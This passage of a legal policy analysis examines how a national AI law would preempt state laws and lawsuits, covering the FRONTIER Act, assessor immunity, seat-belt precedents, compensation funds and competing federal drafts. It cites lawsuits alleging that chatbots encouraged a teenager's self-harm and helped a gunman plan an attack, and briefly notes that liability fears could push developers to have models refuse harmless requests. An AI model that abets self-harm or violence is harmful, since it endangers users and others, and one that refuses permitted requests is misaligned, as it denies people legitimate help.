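Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, making each developer's own plan a legal duty. A developer could then argue that federal law requires it to follow its plan, and that a jury demanding more would be adding a requirement.

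This argument is weaker than the pesticide maker's. The developer writes most of the plan's substance and can make a major change without permission if it publishes a reason within 30 days. No official has decided that the plan makes a particular model safe enough. The family would probably win on the first question, but the words "in addition to" are broad enough that a drafter shouldn't leave the answer to a court.

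The family would have a stronger case if the developer broke its plan, for example by skipping a promised test for self-harm conversations. A state claim based on that failure would be a parallel claim. It might still fail if it depended on proving that the developer had lied to a federal agency, since the Supreme Court barred that kind of claim in the bone-screw case.

#### Outside assessment

An outside assessor may check only whether the developer followed its plan, or may also judge whether the plan is good enough. The broader review gives the developer a better defence, because someone else has considered whether the safeguards are adequate.

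But an assessment isn't necessarily a requirement. Under Obernolte's bill, the largest developers would hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. If an assessor recommended a change, the developer would have to describe its response, but the bill would let it release the model without a favourable report. A favourable report also wouldn't stop the developer from adding more safeguards. A court would probably let the family's suit continue on these facts, though the developer could show the jury the report as evidence that it had been careful.

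#### Government approval

If a federal agency examined the model, approved how the developer trained it to respond to self-harm, and forbade changes without permission, the developer would be in nearly the same position as the maker of the balloon catheter. The family's claim would fail because it would call for different training from what the agency approved and federal law requires.

The family might still win by proving that the developer released a version that differed from the approved one. It could also sue the homework company for leaving out a filter, if the federal approval covered only the model and the clause didn't apply to products built on it.

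| Federal arrangement | Binding requirement specific to the model? | Could the family sue over the model's training? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | No | Yes |
| Published safety plan | Probably not, though the developer must follow it | Probably, and more easily if the developer broke the plan |
| Outside assessment | Probably not, unless the law makes the findings binding | Probably, but a good report helps the developer |
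| Government approval | Yes | Usually only if the model departed from what the agency approved |

Stricter federal review strengthens the argument against allowing lawsuits, as it did for medical devices. Supporters of tough federal oversight can expect companies to ask for protection from lawsuits in return.

Congress could also block more lawsuits without writing a new preemption clause. It might begin by requiring published plans, which probably block few claims, and create a system of approvals five years later. The original clause, unchanged, would then block many more lawsuits.

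An agency that has approved a model after testing whether it could help someone build a biological weapon may know nothing about how the model talks to a depressed teenager. The pesticide ruling left some doubt about whether people can sue over dangers that an agency never considered. A national law should limit any protection from lawsuits to the dangers that the agency examined. Otherwise, an approval based on a weapons test could block a lawsuit over a suicide.

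### Weighing benefits against catastrophe, and assessors nobody can sue

The FRONTIER Act's standard for the largest developers is similar to the FDA's. Under the bill, mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An assessor could therefore find a dangerous model acceptable because it is very useful.

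This is a reasonable way to make policy, but it creates a problem for victims. Suppose an assessor reviews a model that speeds up medical research but slightly raises the chance of a deadly cyberattack. The assessor finds the safeguards acceptable, and an attack then kills 60 people. The finding could still have been right on the evidence available at the time. But the people who benefit from the research are mostly not the people who die in the attack, and the definition doesn't require anyone to compensate the victims.

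The developer would tell a jury that a federally licensed assessor with expertise had already weighed the benefits and the risks. That is close to Justice Scalia's argument about juries in medical device cases. But the assessor is a private firm that the developer hires, and its opinion doesn't bind the developer, so the argument for preemption is much weaker than it was in the catheter case.

The bill's preemption clause reaches only some claims. It bars state requirements that put new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. It might bar a claim that a developer should have warned the public that its model could help with an attack, because the claim would require a disclosure. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, which should protect ordinary negligence claims, but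 it doesn't mention tort claims. The suicide cases are mostly outside the clause because they don't involve catastrophes as the bill defines them.

Relying on "generally applicable" law is a problem for states that try to adapt their law to AI. In 2025, for example, California passed AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Just Security warns that the White House's similar proposal would protect negligence and product liability law only if states don't amend it to single out AI. A state that amends its tort law to close a loophole for AI could therefore risk having that law overridden.

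#### Section 5(q)

Assessors get far more protection than developers. If a catastrophic risk of a model materialises, section 5(q) of the bill makes a licensed assessor that assessed the model immune from all claims for loss under federal and state law. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

The exception is extremely narrow:

- The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 statute on emergency vaccines and drugs. The assessor must have intended a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.
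- The victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.
- The victim can't demand documents until the assessor has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request.
- An assessor that acted consistently with the bill and the department's rules cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct.

An assessor that carelessly skipped half its tests would owe the families of the 60 victims nothing. If the same attack destroyed a hospital's computers, the hospital could not recover its losses from the assessor even if it proved wilful misconduct, because the exception doesn't cover property damage. The developer probably couldn't recover from its own assessor either.

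It is reasonable to give assessors some protection from lawsuits, because an assessor might earn a few million dollars from a review and then face claims for billions, which no insurer would cover on ordinary terms. Without protection, there might be no assessors to hire, or only firms with too few assets to be worth suing. The bill also gives the Commerce Department another way to discipline assessors, by requiring rules for revoking the licence of any whose approved models prove inadequately protected.

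Taking away an assessor's licence doesn't compensate anyone, though, and assessors have a reason to please the developers who pay them. The bill forbids assessors from making knowing misrepresentations, but the fines in its section on assessments apply to developers. Congress could protect victims better and still encourage firms to enter the market by requiring assessors to carry insurance, capping their liability for carelessness and leaving them fully liable for recklessness. The 2005 statute that supplied the definition created a fund for people injured by the products it covers, but Obernolte's bill doesn't create one.

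### Why a savings clause may not save every claim

Congress could include a savings clause saying that nothing in a national AI law affects state tort claims. But *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) showed that implied preemption can defeat a claim that such a clause seems to protect. That case and a later one about seat belts help explain when this happens.

Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda into a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have installed one. Under the federal car safety statute, complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability, a rule that seemed to cover her case.

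The Court ruled against her by five votes to four. The Transportation Department had required carmakers to phase in passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, beginning with 10% of 1987 cars. It had allowed a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash against any one of them and partly because it wanted to learn which worked best. A state duty to put an airbag in every such car would have obstructed that plan.

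In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed a state lawsuit to proceed. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while sitting in an inner rear seat of a minivan, which had a lap belt but no shoulder belt. Federal rules let carmakers install either kind there. Mazda argued that, as in *Geier*, a state lawsuit would take away this choice. All eight justices who took part rejected the argument. The Department of Transportation had allowed lap belts in those seats mainly because shoulder belts would have cost more for little expected benefit, and it was not particularly seeking a mix of the two kinds. The Court reasoned that if every federal choice based on cost blocked lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum safety standard would also become a maximum.

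Both carmakers had chosen an option that the federal rules allowed. Honda won and Mazda lost because the department had different reasons for allowing each choice.

An AI regulator could create the same uncertainty. Suppose it lets developers prevent dangerous answers through either training or filters, and somebody sues because a developer used only filters. If the regulator wanted companies to try both methods so that it could compare them, the developer can rely on *Geier*. If the regulator simply thought that more training would cost too much, the person suing can rely on *Williamson*. The savings clause would be the same in both cases, so the result might depend on a few paragraphs an official wrote years earlier to explain the rule.

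In both car cases, the Court also gave weight to how the government explained its policy at the time of the lawsuit. Such explanations aren't a very stable basis for a victim's rights, since the FDA and the EPA have each changed position on whether their decisions block lawsuits. A savings clause is safer if it mentions implied preemption and states that a choice allowed by federal rules doesn't by itself protect a company that chose badly.

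### When somebody else commits the crime

In its March 2026 framework, the White House advised Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This would make little difference in *Raine*, where no third party committed a crime, but it could matter a great deal in lawsuits over shootings and stalking.

One such suit concerns the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also contested a free-speech defence.

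Other claims concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. According to Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed seven of the suits, OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. If that is right, the company had at least some warning about the shooter eight months before the attack. How much it learned from the flag and what it should have done are questions for the court.

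The case for the White House's advice is that a developer can't supervise everything that millions of users do. The same chemistry information can help a student or a poisoner. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use it. Juries that know a crime happened may think it was easier to predict than it was, and the cost of defending such cases could push developers to refuse harmless requests. Congress accepted a similar argument in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. It left exceptions, including one for sellers who supply a gun to somebody they should know is likely to misuse it.

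However, Just Security points out that state law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. A developer decides how its model responds to someone who describes a plan to kill, and often has records of the conversation. If the developer isn't liable for ignoring such warnings, it has less reason to pay people to read them.

The advice goes too far unless Congress adds an exception for cases where the developer knew or should have known of the risk. Ordinary negligence law already protects a careful company that couldn't foresee a crime. A broad liability shield would help such a company by ending the case sooner, but it would change the final result mostly for companies that had warning or took poor precautions.

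A ban on "penalising" developers might leave damages claims alone, since compensation isn't obviously a penalty, but a ban on "liability" would affect them. Some victims want a court to protect them, rather than compensation or a penalty. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said that it had suspended the account the day before she sued. Immunity from all suits over users' crimes could prevent a court from giving even this kind of temporary protection.

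### What happened when suppliers feared lawsuits

A developer that sells access to a model often supplies a component of someone else's product. The best evidence on how liability affects such suppliers comes from Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, which compared implant materials with other technologies.

In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, a polymer made by DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. Litigation over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

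Galasso and Luo used this sudden rise in risk as a natural experiment. They compared new patents for implants with those for other medical technologies, before and after 1990. The other technologies faced many of the same changes in health spending and regulation but did not depend on the suppliers who feared being sued. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the comparison group. The study found no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves, which suggests that the suppliers kept innovating for other markets.

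In 1998 Congress passed a narrow remedy, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets most suppliers of implant materials leave a lawsuit early unless they made or sold the implant, or supplied material that didn't meet the agreed specifications. Patients can still sue the implant's manufacturer.

The study supports a plausible worry that AI developers may refuse to supply companies that work with children or patients. The homework company, like Vitek, may have too little money to pay for a serious injury, so the family's lawyers will seek payment from the developer. If the developer can't predict what it might owe, it may give up these customers, who are only a small part of its business, and people would lose the products they use.

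The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and had no part in designing the jaw implant. An AI developer trains the behaviour that a family may be complaining about, so it is often the company best able to prevent the harm. Second, implants were a tiny market for DuPont, while selling access to models is a central business for several AI developers, who are unlikely to abandon it altogether. The study is also limited because it counts patents, which don't show whether patients lost good implants or were spared more bad ones.

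A version of the 1998 law could suit AI better than general immunity for developers. A developer could be dismissed from a lawsuit over the homework company's own faults, such as removing a filter, if it had documented its model's limits accurately and met its contract. It would remain a defendant in a lawsuit over how it trained the model. Courts would have to be able to tell the two kinds of fault apart, which is harder with software than with a piece of plastic.

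### What could replace lawsuits

Congress has sometimes passed statutes that both limit lawsuits and set up another way to pay victims. Its schemes for vaccines and nuclear power are the most useful models for AI, and they suit very different kinds of harm.

#### Vaccines: small levies and payment without proof of fault

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine multiplied, and two of its three American manufacturers left the market. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Buyers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and the money goes into a fund. An injured person files a claim against the government, and a specialist judge decides it.

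The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and at most $250,000 for a death. It has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

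Claimants can turn down an award and sue, but most have few claims left to bring. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the statute bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their designs when science allows.

A similar fund could pay families faster than *Raine* has moved, and could help people whose claims are too small to interest a lawyer. It would also be easy to finance. If a levy of $1 a year on 100 million chatbot users raised $100 million, it could pay 400 awards of $250,000. (These figures are invented.)

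Doctors can draw up a table of a vaccine's known side effects and roughly when they appear. No comparable table exists for chatbots, whose effects depend on long conversations with people who may already be ill. A chatbot compensation fund would therefore have to investigate causation in most cases, and would lose much of its speed. A flat levy would also charge a careful company as much per user as a careless one. The fund makes more sense as an extra option than as the only remedy, at least until researchers understand these injuries much better.

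#### Nuclear power: shared insurance for a disaster

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, deals with rare and enormous nuclear accidents. The operator of each large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This provides about $16 billion in total. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else victims need.

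Victims of nuclear accidents still bring claims, largely under state tort law, but a federal court can gather them in one place. In the most serious accidents, companies must give up some of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The insurance also covers whoever is legally responsible, including a firm that supplied a faulty pump, so suppliers don't face the risk that drove DuPont out of the implant business. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far less than the full amount available.

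This arrangement suits the catastrophes in the FRONTIER Act much better than a vaccine-style fund does. A few identifiable companies create the risk, a single event could bankrupt any of them, and the victims might otherwise recover almost nothing. Sharing the cost of compensation would also give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

Applying the nuclear industry's $16 billion liability scheme to AI would cost more per company, because there are about 95 American power reactors and far fewer frontier developers. If six developers had to provide the same amount, each would owe about $2.7 billion. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors and very little with AI catastrophes, so the first premiums would be guesses. The scheme's cap on liability is also a subsidy, since the public or the victims bear any loss above it, and a developer protected by a low cap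 would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

Neither scheme does much to uncover internal documents like those that lawyers obtained from Monsanto. Vaccine claimants don't have to prove what a manufacturer knew, so they have little reason to ask for its emails. If Congress moved AI claims into a fund, a regulator's power to obtain and publish such records would matter even more.

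## Choosing how far a national law should reach

After settling what happens to injury lawsuits, Congress has to decide how much state legislation to displace. Since May 2025 the White House and members of Congress have proposed everything from a ban on nearly all state AI laws to a federal minimum that would displace very few. The proposals also differ in what they would replace the state laws with. Even a clause that looks modest can do damage if it removes more state law than the federal government replaces.

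### A ban with no national rules

The ten-year ban that the House approved in May 2025 was the broadest of these proposals. With a few exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce", as Bullock quotes it. One exception covered laws that treated AI like any other technology, so a state could still have used its ordinary fraud statute against somebody who cheated people with a chatbot. But it couldn't have required the homework chatbot to tell children they were talking to a machine.

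A ban this wide has some practical advantages. Nobody has to decide whether a state law regulates models or their use, and a state can't avoid the ban by relabelling its law. Bullock, who criticised the ban, accepts that early regulation can lock in bad rules and that a polarised Congress may struggle to pass a series of narrower preemption laws.

Congress would have removed the state rules without writing any of its own. It has done this before, but much more carefully. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, governments had spent decades learning how air travel worked. Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes but left alone their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Bullock also imagines a similar ban on state regulation of electricity in its early years, which would have left federal officials to license electricians and decide where to bury power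 lines. The comparison is a little harsh, since the AI ban would have expired after ten years. But AI products change so quickly that the ban would have covered many that nobody in the House had heard of.

The ban's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", shortened it and tied it to broadband money, but they never added a federal rule. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. Bullock concluded that any future ban would have a realistic chance only if it came with real federal policy.

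### What a president or an agency can do alone

President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and signed Executive Order 14365 a month later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that displacing state AI laws will still take a bipartisan deal, even with all three branches involved. The order can't displace state law by itself, so it relies on indirect methods.

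To challenge a state law, the Justice Department's litigation task force needs a claim under the Constitution or an existing federal statute, such as the equal-protection argument against Colorado. A conflict with the executive order isn't enough. A victory would bind only the parties to that case, so the government might have to sue again over a similar law in another state.

The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money, as far as federal law allows, from states whose AI laws it considers onerous. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on grants to states to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to connect homes to the internet and did not tell states that they could lose the money because of their AI laws, so a state that lost funds would have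 a strong case. But the bills in Tennessee and Missouri suggest that a threat can influence legislators before any court rules on it.

The last method relies on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. The order called for the commission to explain when that ban displaces state laws that make companies alter an AI model's truthful answers. The theory is that a company can't obey such a law without deceiving its customers. The commission proposed its policy statement in July 2026.

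Even if courts accepted this theory, it would apply to few of the laws discussed so far. Reminders to take a break, alerts to parents and notices to job applicants don't make any answer false. The theory fits best where a state would make a model answer the same factual question differently.

A policy statement is also only an agency's opinion about the law. In the 2009 ruling on a brand-name drug, the Supreme Court gave little weight to the FDA's statement, in the introduction to a regulation, that its labelling decisions displaced state lawsuits. This was partly because the FDA had reversed its position without first asking the states for comments. The trade commission avoided that mistake by publishing a proposal. But since 2024 judges have had to interpret unclear federal statutes for themselves rather than defer to an agency, so the commission can't settle the question.

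The president can act faster without Congress, but the result may not last, which is a disadvantage even for companies that welcome it. The next president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, and a company that stopped complying with a state law because of the order could face penalties for the intervening years.

### The "undue burden" standard

The White House asked Congress for a statute in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House framework says states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could regulate how AI is used, provided they didn't unduly burden lawful uses.

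The framework therefore sensibly treats model rules and use rules differently, but "unduly" is too vague to apply to actual laws. Suppose a state requires age checks that cost the homework company $100,000 a year and drive away 5% of its users. The framework doesn't specify whether a judge should consider the burden on this company or on the whole industry, how large a burden is too large, or what to weigh it against. As Just Security pointed out, it leaves out a law's benefits, so "undue" might mean only "too expensive", and judges would disagree about where to set the limit.

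The vagueness would also hurt the companies that want preemption. They want to know in advance which rules apply, and under this standard they would find out only by suing over one state law at a time.

Congress could make the phrase more precise. The Americans with Disabilities Act excuses employers from changes that would cause "undue hardship" and lists factors for judging hardship, such as the cost of the change and the employer's size and resources. An AI statute could also list factors, including benefits to the public, and specify who has to prove what. This would make rulings easier to predict, although courts would still have to judge each law separately.

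The framework would preserve "generally applicable" child-protection laws, including those against sexual images of children made with AI. But California's SB 1119 applies only to companion chatbots, so a company could argue that it isn't generally applicable and so the national law overrides it. A drafter who wants to preserve such laws needs to mention laws written specifically for AI.

### A duty of care with a wide override

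The draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would also override state AI laws, but it would give the federal government a much larger role. According to Stan, companies would have to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

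A wide override is easier to justify when federal experts examine a model and can stop its release, because a state's own review would then add less. It would also prevent a state such as California from blocking a model that the federal government had approved. But these reasons justify overriding only state laws about the same dangers. If the federal duty covers catastrophes and the override also covers state laws on chatbots and hiring tools, people would lose the protections in those laws without getting federal ones to replace them, much as they would have under the 2025 ban.

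Senator Marsha Blackburn's rival draft has a broader duty of care. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty on developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, which would include many harms that are not catastrophic. A duty that broad could replace more state law, but it would give companies much less guidance than a specific rule about, say, suicide protocols.

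### A three-year ceiling on model development

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" but preserved state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model".

In return, the draft would have created federal requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was receiving $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could have obtained companies' confidential reports and enforced the federal requirements in court, so enforcement wouldn't have depended entirely on the Justice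 Department.

Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and two other California laws, AB 2013 and SB 942, as preempted. Roll Call noted that the draft itself makes no such distinction, but the difference matters in practice. Similar federal duties would have replaced the frontier laws. But transparency duties that apply only to frontier developers would have replaced AB 2013, which covers training data. Voluntary federal standards would have replaced part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

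The draft's federal duties concerned only catastrophic risk, but its ban covered any state law aimed at model development, whatever the law's purpose. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft roughly met that test on frontier safety but not on training data. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

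#### Does "model development" mean less than "development"?

Close readers of the draft disagreed about how much state law it would displace. In an analysis for LawAI, Bullock called its preemption "sweeping". He expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, and to block laws that companies could obey only by "altering development practices". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, called the preemption extremely narrow and accused him of repeatedly leaving out the word "model".

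The reply starts from the draft's definitions, which treat a model as a set of weights. Few companies train important models, while hundreds of thousands of people and companies build products with them. Many state laws call those builders "developers" too, but the draft would treat most of what they do as deployment. Colorado's new act covers the makers of decision software, few of whom train models. Idaho's chatbot law applies to whoever offers the service, and companies can comply through disclosures, filters and account settings. On this view, the draft would override little beyond the frontier laws, AB 2013 and some of California's privacy rules.

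The reply is right about most state laws, and Bullock's claim that the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's act looks too strong. But the word "model" narrows the clause less than the reply suggests, because the draft's definition of development includes fine-tuning. If the homework company fine-tunes a model on its tutoring conversations, it is probably developing a model under that definition, and many small companies fine-tune models too. The ban could then protect them from state rules about that work, even though the federal frontier duties would never apply to them.

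The word "specifically" also leaves unclear whether national law would override a use rule that a company can obey only by retraining its model, like California's vetoed AB 1064. According to the reply, it is doubtful that such a law "specifically" regulates model development. *Bates* supports that doubt, because the Supreme Court refused in that case to guess how a company would react to a verdict. Bullock's prediction is still plausible, because judges dislike laws that achieve indirectly what Congress has forbidden. Since two informed readers can disagree this much, Congress should add a sentence about such laws instead of relying on the word "specifically".

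Texas's AI statute is a harder case. It prohibits developing a system with the intention of producing sexual images of children. The reply points out that Texas can't seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed, and argues that the draft would therefore preserve the law. But the statute prohibits the development itself, so a company that trained its own model for this purpose could argue that Texas was punishing it for the training. Legislators wouldn't want that argument to succeed, and a drafter should therefore name intentional crimes as an exception to preemption.

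#### What a sunset does

A sunset is a date on which a provision expires. Trahan's office presented the three-year sunset as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. The sunset fits Bullock's account of earlier technologies, in which the national and state governments divided authority over decades and adjusted to events. It also limits the damage if Congress divides that authority badly.

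But temporary preemption can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Companies that benefit from a ban have a strong reason to lobby for renewal, while people who would have been helped by a suspended state law may not know the law exists.

If the ban expires, all the state statutes could come back into force on the same day, including some that legislatures hadn't updated for three years, because a ban on enforcement leaves them on the books. The clause should give companies notice and specify whether a state may then punish what they did while the ban was in force. Congress should also decide whether the federal duties expire with the ban. Letting them expire could leave the country without national rules if Congress missed the deadline, while keeping them would make companies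 the ones who needed Congress to act.

### A ceiling on three subjects

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they replaced the general ban on regulating model development with a list of subjects. Section 9, in the text released by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on these subjects:

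- what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks, including its safety policies and test results
- outside audits and assessments of how it manages those risks, including any approval that a state requires before release
- its reports to governments about safety and security incidents

The act would impose federal duties on all three subjects, so it comes close to matching preemption to federal policy, as Bullock recommends. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption after having concerns about the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* is more critical, because the bill would still preempt state safeguards. Section 9 also has no sunset clause.

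State attorneys general who opt in would receive developers' reports and could enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. States would lose the power to write these duties but could seek larger penalties when developers violate them. States would also depend on the Commerce Department to keep the duties demanding, since its rules would set what a safety plan must contain at minimum.

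#### What the savings clauses protect

Section 9 preserves state authority over four kinds of law:

1. Generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers.
2. Rules for deployers and users, provided that "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" about developing, training, evaluating or releasing a model.
3. Laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI, including rules on self-harm content, age checks and parental controls.
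4. Rules for state governments' own purchases and use of AI.

The clause on minors has no conditions, so a state could apparently require the developer of the homework chatbot's model to retrain it to stop encouraging children to harm themselves. A law requiring the same for adults would fail the condition on rules for deployers.

That failure wouldn't be enough to preempt the law, though, because section 9 displaces only duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a duty to retrain a model is none of these. Section 9 also wouldn't clearly forbid a state from requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, as California's vetoed 2024 bill would have done. It is odd for Congress to stop a state from asking for a report while leaving it free to impose a far more expensive requirement.

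Developers would respond by arguing implied preemption. The bill would let the Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the department could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. A developer could argue, much as Honda did in *Geier*, that a state shutdown order would upset the balance these limits set. The savings clauses offer limited help because they control the meaning only of "this section", so a court could still find that the state order conflicts with the rest of the act. Congress should either add safety duties to the list or say that states may impose them.

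#### Problems that a few words would fix

If the word "new" means "later than this act", SB 53 would remain fully in force, but if it means "additional to the federal duties", the act would override the parts of SB 53 that go further. Trahan's office named the three state frontier laws as targets, and the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* promises a uniform standard, so the sponsors probably meant the second meaning. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary, describes the bill as stopping states from passing new laws. Relying on the sponsors' intentions is risky, because in *Riegel*, a medical device case, the Court followed the statute's words.

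The ban also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects anybody who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless they are solely a deployer. Its limits on state incident reporting apply to safety and security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. A state therefore couldn't require the maker of a small medical model to report the theft of its weights, and the federal act wouldn't require that report either.

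Companies that both train and deploy models get a further advantage. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to report suicide attempts by adult users. OpenAI could argue that it is exempt because it is a developer and these are safety incidents involving its model. The homework company could not argue this if it only licenses its model. Congress could deal with both problems by limiting the ban to frontier models and to what a company does as their developer.

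The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules, but section 9 doesn't delay preemption until they exist. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary, warns that the federal scheme might not survive court review and calls displacing named state laws in the meantime "a bold bet". If a court struck down the federal duties but left section 9 standing, the public could lose both sets of rules. A better clause would begin preemption on each subject when the federal rules on it take effect, and suspend preemption if a court blocks those rules.

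The same commentary calls it regrettable that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Without it, an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the Commerce Department. But California's protection for employees of frontier developers would probably survive, because whistleblowing isn't among the subjects on which the bill would displace state law. An advantage of preempting by subject is that states keep their rules on subjects that Congress overlooks or chooses not to address.

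### Waivers on the model of car emissions

Congress could also set a ceiling and let a state apply to exceed it. The Clean Air Act does this for California, which can seek permission to set its own car emissions standards. Trahan's office cited that law as a model for the June draft, which included the law's shared enforcement but not this more unusual feature.

California first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the act's requirements, such as giving manufacturers enough time to comply. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but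 only in identical form, so carmakers have to meet at most two sets of standards.

The presumption in favour of the state makes this different from the exemptions for medical devices, which the FDA could grant or withhold as it chose. A waiver for AI could let one state try a stricter requirement, such as Illinois's audits, while developers would face no more than two sets of rules.

California's waivers, however, have been unstable. The agency refused one on greenhouse gases in 2008 and granted it the next year under a new president. It withdrew part of another in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions cancelling three more, and California sued. A developer could spend two years preparing for a state standard and then find that it no longer applied.

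The Clean Air Act's criteria would need to change too. California's smog comes partly from its geography, and no state has a comparable local reason for a different rule on AI models. The test in an AI statute could instead be whether the state's duty addresses a danger that the federal rules don't cover, and whether developers can comply without training a separate model. Congress would also have to decide which states may apply. If only California could, people elsewhere would have even more reason to complain about rules from a legislature they didn't elect.

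### A floor that states may exceed

Two proposals for a federal minimum appeared on November 19. Trahan announced a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three sponsors were still collecting advice on the text.

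A floor is the safest choice if Congress doubts its own rules. States with no rules of their own get the federal protection, and Illinois keeps its audits. If the Commerce Department enforces the federal duties badly, state duties still apply. A floor also avoids most of the sorting problems described above, because a misclassified state law usually stays in force.

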